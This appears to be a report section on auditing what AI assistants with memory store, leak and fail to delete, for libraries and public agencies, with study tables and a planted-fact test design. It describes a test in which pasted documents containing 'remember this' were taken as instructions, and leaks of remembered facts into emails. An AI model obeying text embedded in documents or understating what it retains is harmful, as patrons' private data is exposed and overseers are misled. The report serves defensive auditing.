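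The library's managers did not obtain the contract until April 2019, because a regional consortium had signed it for them. When the jurors asked for it, the library sent a link to the vendor's general terms of use. The contract itself had no provision for removing one patron's records and didn't explain how a library could leave and be sure the vendor had removed everything.

A vendor's assurances can be just as weak. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province approved 20 vendors of AI scribes, programs that write medical notes from recorded appointments. Eleven of the 20 supplied no outside audit report or security certificate, although all of them declared that they had the necessary documents. The evaluators relied on the vendors' own statements that they kept patients' data in Canada. When a vendor sent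 an audit report, the evaluators checked whether it had arrived on time and whether it listed any exceptions, but not whether it covered the risks of AI.

The evaluators also let vendors produce sample notes on their own premises and sign a statement that they hadn't edited them. Even so, the notes from all 20 systems contained errors. A library that buys an assistant based on a certificate and a signed statement has about as much information as Ontario had.

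Auditors can be more certain about the parts of a system they can inspect. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, an administrator can search the mailboxes for memory items, but Microsoft also holds diagnostic data outside them. In a letter to the Dutch government's purchasing office, Microsoft committed to keeping personal data in those records for no more than 18 months, with exceptions for security and legal purposes. An agency that inspected only its mailboxes could report that everything had expired while Microsoft still held some personal data.

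The software also has to record enough about each item for an auditor to check it. If an item has no date, for example, nobody can tell whether it has expired. Ding and colleagues argue that an item should carry its source, its date and a rule for who may use it. Their pilot suggested that current memory programs don't expose some of the details an auditor would need.

Questioning the assistant through test accounts needs no help from the vendor, so outsiders can do it.

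### Five assistants, two invented people

In June and July 2026, Jarin and colleagues carried out the broadest outside test of this kind. They opened free consumer accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion app. They invented two people and gave each 83 personal attributes, from a name and a favourite food to debts, illnesses and a criminal record. A program then typed conversations into each product's website, because the vendors' programming interfaces don't include memory.

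In one set of conversations, the invented user mentioned the attributes while asking for help with ordinary tasks, such as writing an email. In the other, the user pasted in a document containing phrases like "remember this" and asked the assistant to summarise or rewrite it. This tested whether the assistant would treat text in the document as an instruction from the user.

The researchers then questioned the assistants about each attribute, sometimes plainly and sometimes indirectly or under pressure. They did this with all memory in place, again after deleting the chats, and again after deleting both the chats and the saved memories. The study took about 3,800 sessions. GPT-4.1 compared the answers with the true values, and its judgements matched those of humans on 99% of a sample of 500.

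To measure storage, the researchers looked at accounts whose chats they had deleted, where only lasting memory should have remained. They counted an attribute as stored if it appeared on the user's memory page or if the assistant revealed it when asked directly. The last column of the table compares these two checks for each attribute.

| Assistant | Stored after ordinary conversations | Stored after pasted documents | Extra attributes that direct questions revealed, after ordinary conversations |
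|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 84% | 31 points |
| Replika | 59% | 47% | 10 points |
| Copilot | 40% | 65% | 35 points |
| Gemini | 34% | 45% | 30 points |
| Claude | 31% | 47% | 0 points |
| Average | 49% | 58% | 21 points |

The gap averaged about 20 points but varied widely between assistants. Claude's memory page showed as many attributes as direct questions revealed. ChatGPT's page showed 40% of the attributes, while direct questions revealed 71%. Gemini's and Copilot's pages showed none after ordinary conversations, so a user who checked them would have concluded that the assistants had stored nothing. A general question such as "What do you remember about me?" revealed little more than the page and, on average, 19 points less than asking about each attribute, so an auditor who relies on the page or a general question will undercount what is stored.

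The results for pasted documents matter most for staff. Pasting in documents raised Copilot's storage by 25 points. Claude stored no identifiers, such as email addresses, after ordinary conversations, but stored half of them when documents were pasted in. If a staff user pastes in a resident's email, as a Bellingham employee did, and the email says "please remember that I can't manage stairs", an assistant with memory might take this as an instruction to itself. The study doesn't measure how often assistants store facts about other people, because its documents were about the user.

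The researchers also tested whether remembered facts could reach other people, using Gemini because the other four products would not send emails on their own. They counted a leak when a delivered email contained an attribute that nobody had mentioned in that session. This happened in 31.9% of the tests, and 59 of the 83 attributes leaked at least once, including a home address and a student's immigration status. Identifiers leaked much less often, at about 10%. The researchers assumed that a hostile or careless prompt had triggered the email, so the test shows that such leaks can happen, but 31.9% isn't an estimate of how often they occur in ordinary letters.

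### What remained after deletion

To measure post-deletion leakage, the researchers deleted everything the products allowed, waited 48 hours and asked again. The figures are the percentage of questions that still revealed the deleted attribute.

| Assistant | Ordinary conversations, direct questions | Ordinary conversations, indirect questions | Pasted documents, direct questions | Pasted documents, indirect questions | Mean |
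|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 6.4 | 28.3 | 9.9 | 17.8 |
| Replika | 13.4 | 12.1 | 17.8 | 18.2 | 15.4 |
| Copilot | 23.8 | 13.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 10.4 |
| Gemini | 0.0 | 2.9 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Claude | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Every product still revealed some deleted information. ChatGPT revealed a fictional user's visa approval and bowel disease, and Replika revealed mental-health details in about 69% of its answers to questions about them. ChatGPT did worst on direct questions, which a spouse or clerk using the same computer might ask.

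I'd be careful about the ranking in the middle of the table.

Copilot's leakage was 23.8% in one set of accounts and 1.9% in the other, although the product and its delete buttons were the same. The study used only two invented people, so it can't show whether either result is typical of Copilot or peculiar to one account or one week. The contrast between ChatGPT and Claude is more believable, because each gave similar results in both sets.

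The 48-hour wait may also have been too short. For the workplace version of Copilot, Microsoft says inferred details can take up to seven days to disappear after a user deletes the chats. The consumer version may work differently, but some leaks on the third day could have come from slow deletion. Slow deletion could also have inflated the gap between visible and stored memory, which the researchers also measured after deleting chats. Asking again after a month would have separated slow deletion from failed deletion. Gemini's figure needs a further qualification because its option to delete all memories was missing, so the researchers could delete only its chats.

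The study also doesn't fully rule out guessing. The researchers chose rare values and used an older language model to check that they were improbable, so an assistant is unlikely to guess an invented passport number. But some attributes have only a few possible values. After the pasted documents, ChatGPT's leaks were mainly about sexual orientation, relationship status, alcohol use and the household, and an assistant that guesses "single" will often be right. Jarin and colleagues had no matching account that never received the facts, so they couldn't measure how often a correct guess looked like a leak.

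The study may also make the products look better than they are. Its questions were fairly simple, and it counted a fact as forgotten even if the assistant had kept it and only declined to reveal it. The study used free consumer accounts, so a library that buys a managed product would have to test that product itself.

### A test a library could run

A library can use the matched design that Saleh and colleagues applied to deleted secrets, and add a comparison their study lacked, an account from which the information is not deleted. Staff invent patrons and one fact about each, such as an appointment at "the Quillmere clinic". They draw the name in each fact at random from a long list of made-up names, so that no assistant could know or guess it.

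1. Staff set up test accounts that look like ordinary patrons' accounts and don't tell the vendor which they are.
2. They divide the accounts at random into three groups. In two groups, the invented patron asks for help with moving an appointment at the Quillmere clinic. In the never-told group, the patron asks the same thing about "a clinic".
3. One of the groups that mentioned the clinic deletes the conversation and any memories, using only the buttons a patron would have. The other keeps everything.
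4. Staff wait as long as the library's policy says deletion can take.
5. They open a new session in each account and ask one plain question, such as which clinic the appointment was at.
6. A colleague who doesn't know which account is which reads the full replies and marks every one that contains the right name.

If the assistant still names the clinic in an account where the fact was deleted, a copy has survived. If it can't name the clinic in the accounts that kept the fact, it never remembered it, and a clean result from the accounts that deleted it means little. The accounts that were never told the fact show how often the assistant guesses correctly. If it names another test patron's clinic in one of those accounts, the software is mixing up people's memories, which is worse than slow deletion.

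To test expiry, staff let the retention period run out without deleting the fact. They should then ask each account about it only once, because an answer that reveals the fact can put it back into the assistant's memory. A person should score the replies, because a program missed some of the revealed secrets in tests by Saleh and colleagues.

A clean result shows only that the assistant didn't reveal the fact. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, built a memory that could exclude one exchange. It disclosed fewer deleted answers than a model that was only told to forget, but an attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never held the exchange. Because the planted name "Quillmere" occurs nowhere else, an inspector can also search the vendor's logs, summaries and backups for it. The index entries don't contain the name, but the inspector can look them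 up by account number.

Since the patrons don't exist, the library can publish the entire test, including the replies, without exposing anyone.

### How many accounts are enough

If deletion fails for a share *p* of accounts, the chance of finding no failures in *n* independent test accounts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 test accounts, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A library that finds no failures in 300 accounts can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. When a test finds no failures, dividing three by the number of accounts tested gives approximately this upper limit.

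A smaller test can still detect a high failure rate. If the failure rate is 5%, the chance that a test of 59 accounts finds no leaks is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, so the test has about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

| True failure rate | Chance that 59 accounts show a leak | Chance that 300 accounts show a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 2% | 70% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 45% | 95% |
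| 0.1% | 6% | 26% |

A test of 59 accounts would probably expose a product that leaks as much as ChatGPT did in the summer of 2026, but it would miss a 2% leak rate about three times in ten. No affordable test will find a fault that affects one patron in a thousand. If 2,000 patrons a year delete something, a 1% leak rate means that information from 20 of them survives, so the library should report a rate "below 1%" rather than say "deletion works".

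Saleh and colleagues tested 200 assistants that had never received the secret, and none gave the correct answer. By the same arithmetic, the rate of lucky guesses is below about 1.5%.

These calculations assume that the tests are independent. If deletion fails for a whole account at once, asking 100 questions in each of three accounts is closer to three tests than to 300. FORGETMENOT has this weakness, since its thousands of questions concerned two invented people. A small library couldn't easily run 300 accounts, but a cooperative could. If the 30 Southern Adirondack libraries shared one assistant, each would need to delete the planted fact in ten accounts. The comparison groups can be smaller. The cooperative should repeat the test after the vendor changes the product, because a clean result doesn't cover memory features added later.

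One leak in 300 would raise the upper limit on the leak rate to about 1.6%. The cause would then matter more than the percentage, because the vendor would have a leak to trace and should be able to find the copy that survived.

### Logs that keep what the library promised to forget

An auditor needs logs to check expiry and access, but a log can keep the information that the policy requires to be deleted. If an entry reads "deleted: considering bankruptcy", the patron's secret is still in the log, which may last longer than the memory and have more readers.

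The usual remedy is to log the event without the content, recording, for example, that item 7731 was created on 2 May and deleted by its owner on 4 May. An auditor can then check the timing and see that a librarian opened a patron's memories on a day when she had no reason to, but can't see what anyone typed. In Ontario, the government's monitoring tool recorded which AI websites employees visited and how long their queries were, but not what they uploaded. The Auditor General of Ontario could therefore report that 12,000 employees had visited about 400 AI-related sites in five months, and that a security tool had rated 60% of the sites unsafe, but could not tell from the records whether anyone had pasted in a resident's health card.

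A library should accept that limit for patrons, because an auditor should not read their questions. Staff users are different. The purchasing officer's conversation about the snow-clearing criteria belongs in the contract file, where an auditor can read it without a second copy in the log.

An event log still reveals information about a person. It might show that one account opened the assistant at 9:40 on three mornings and deleted everything on the third, which a divorce lawyer could use. Privacy Company, a Dutch consultancy that assessed Copilot for the education cooperative SURF, rated the 18-month retention of coded metadata as a medium risk and called the period excessive. A library could keep its event log for six months, which allows time for two quarterly checks, and identify accounts by a random code that it changes regularly.

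Daily totals of the items stored, added, expired and deleted identify almost nobody, and the library can keep them for years. An auditor can use them to check that the number of items in memory matches the recorded changes. Suppose the system holds 11,950 items in the morning. During the day the software adds 400, 388 expire and patrons delete seven, so 11,955 should remain. If the database contains 11,967, twelve items are unaccounted for, and the auditor can ask which ones. Items under a legal hold stay in the total and appear on the register. The totals don't reveal hidden copies, such as a summary that survives after the original item is deleted, so they complement the planted facts.

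Keyed fingerprints of deleted items, like those in the tests by Saleh and colleagues, can help an auditor find exact copies that remain. The auditor computes fingerprints of all the live items and compares them with those of the deleted ones. Only identical text produces a match, so this method misses a copy with one changed capital letter, or a summary that says "in debt" where the item said "considering bankruptcy". The library should destroy the key after each audit and start again with a new one, so that nobody can use the old key to test guesses about what was deleted.

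### Who should do it

Library staff are well placed to make the inventory because they know where the sign-up sheets and forgotten spreadsheets are. San Francisco Public Library carried out its first formal data audit in February and March 2007. According to the library's *SFPL Data Privacy Audit*, the inventory covered eight areas, from circulation to meeting rooms, and practice mostly agreed with policy, except that the library hadn't made its privacy policy visible enough. The audit recommended naming privacy officers to manage later reviews.

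For online databases, though, the library had no physical control over the vendors and relied on licence terms and the vendors' own policies. A staff inventory has the same limit when a vendor hosts the assistant. Staff may also hesitate to report their colleagues' mistakes. The Library Freedom Project recommends telling everyone that the purpose isn't to assign blame, and suggests that non-supervisors could do the interviews.

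A city's internal auditor is more independent, but how an audit is done matters as much as who does it. For the City of Fort Worth's *Artificial Intelligence Audit* (2026), auditors surveyed 27 departments about AI. Eighteen said they used it, five said they didn't and four never answered. The auditors also interviewed employees, watched some of them work with AI and reviewed what they produced. Apart from emergency and police services, whose work requires such data, they identified no case of staff using AI with confidential or personal information.

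That finding is weaker than it sounds, because an employee is unlikely to paste in a resident's medical letter while an auditor watches, and the audit's listed methods don't include reading chat logs. In Bellingham, a reporter who read the logs found residents' emails in them. Fort Worth's auditors acknowledged that AI use is hard to track. Planting a few facts or reading a sample of real staff logs would have given them better evidence than the survey.

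State auditors can examine agencies that are reluctant to examine themselves. New York's Office for the Aging offers lonely older people an AI companion, which the agency judged effective. Tina Kim, a deputy state comptroller, told CBS6 that the company behind the companion keeps what people tell it, and that the company, not the agency, owns the data. But such audits are rare and cover a few agencies at a time.

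Organizations that buy together can get a vendor to address some of the problems an audit finds. For SURF, which buys technology for Dutch schools and universities, Privacy Company originally identified four high risks in Copilot. Microsoft took or announced measures against all four, and the updated assessment listed nine low risks and two medium ones, including the long retention of metadata. In *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, Kimmijser gives Microsoft's view that the latest review, in May 2026, left the recommendation unchanged and that responsible use remains possible.

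Library staff can make the inventory and keep the register of holds. A cooperative can run the planted-fact test, which needs no permission to enter the vendor's systems. The remaining work, such as searching backups and checking holds against the register, requires an outside examiner, and is possible only if the contract gives the library a right of inspection that it can pass on to the examiner.

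In *AI Can't Keep Your Secrets* (2025), the Utah State Privacy Auditor invites people to request an audit of how a particular government body uses generative AI. A library patron in Weber County could request one to find out what the library's BrAIny assistant keeps. Because BrAIny runs on the library's own hardware, an auditor could both question it through test accounts and search its disks.
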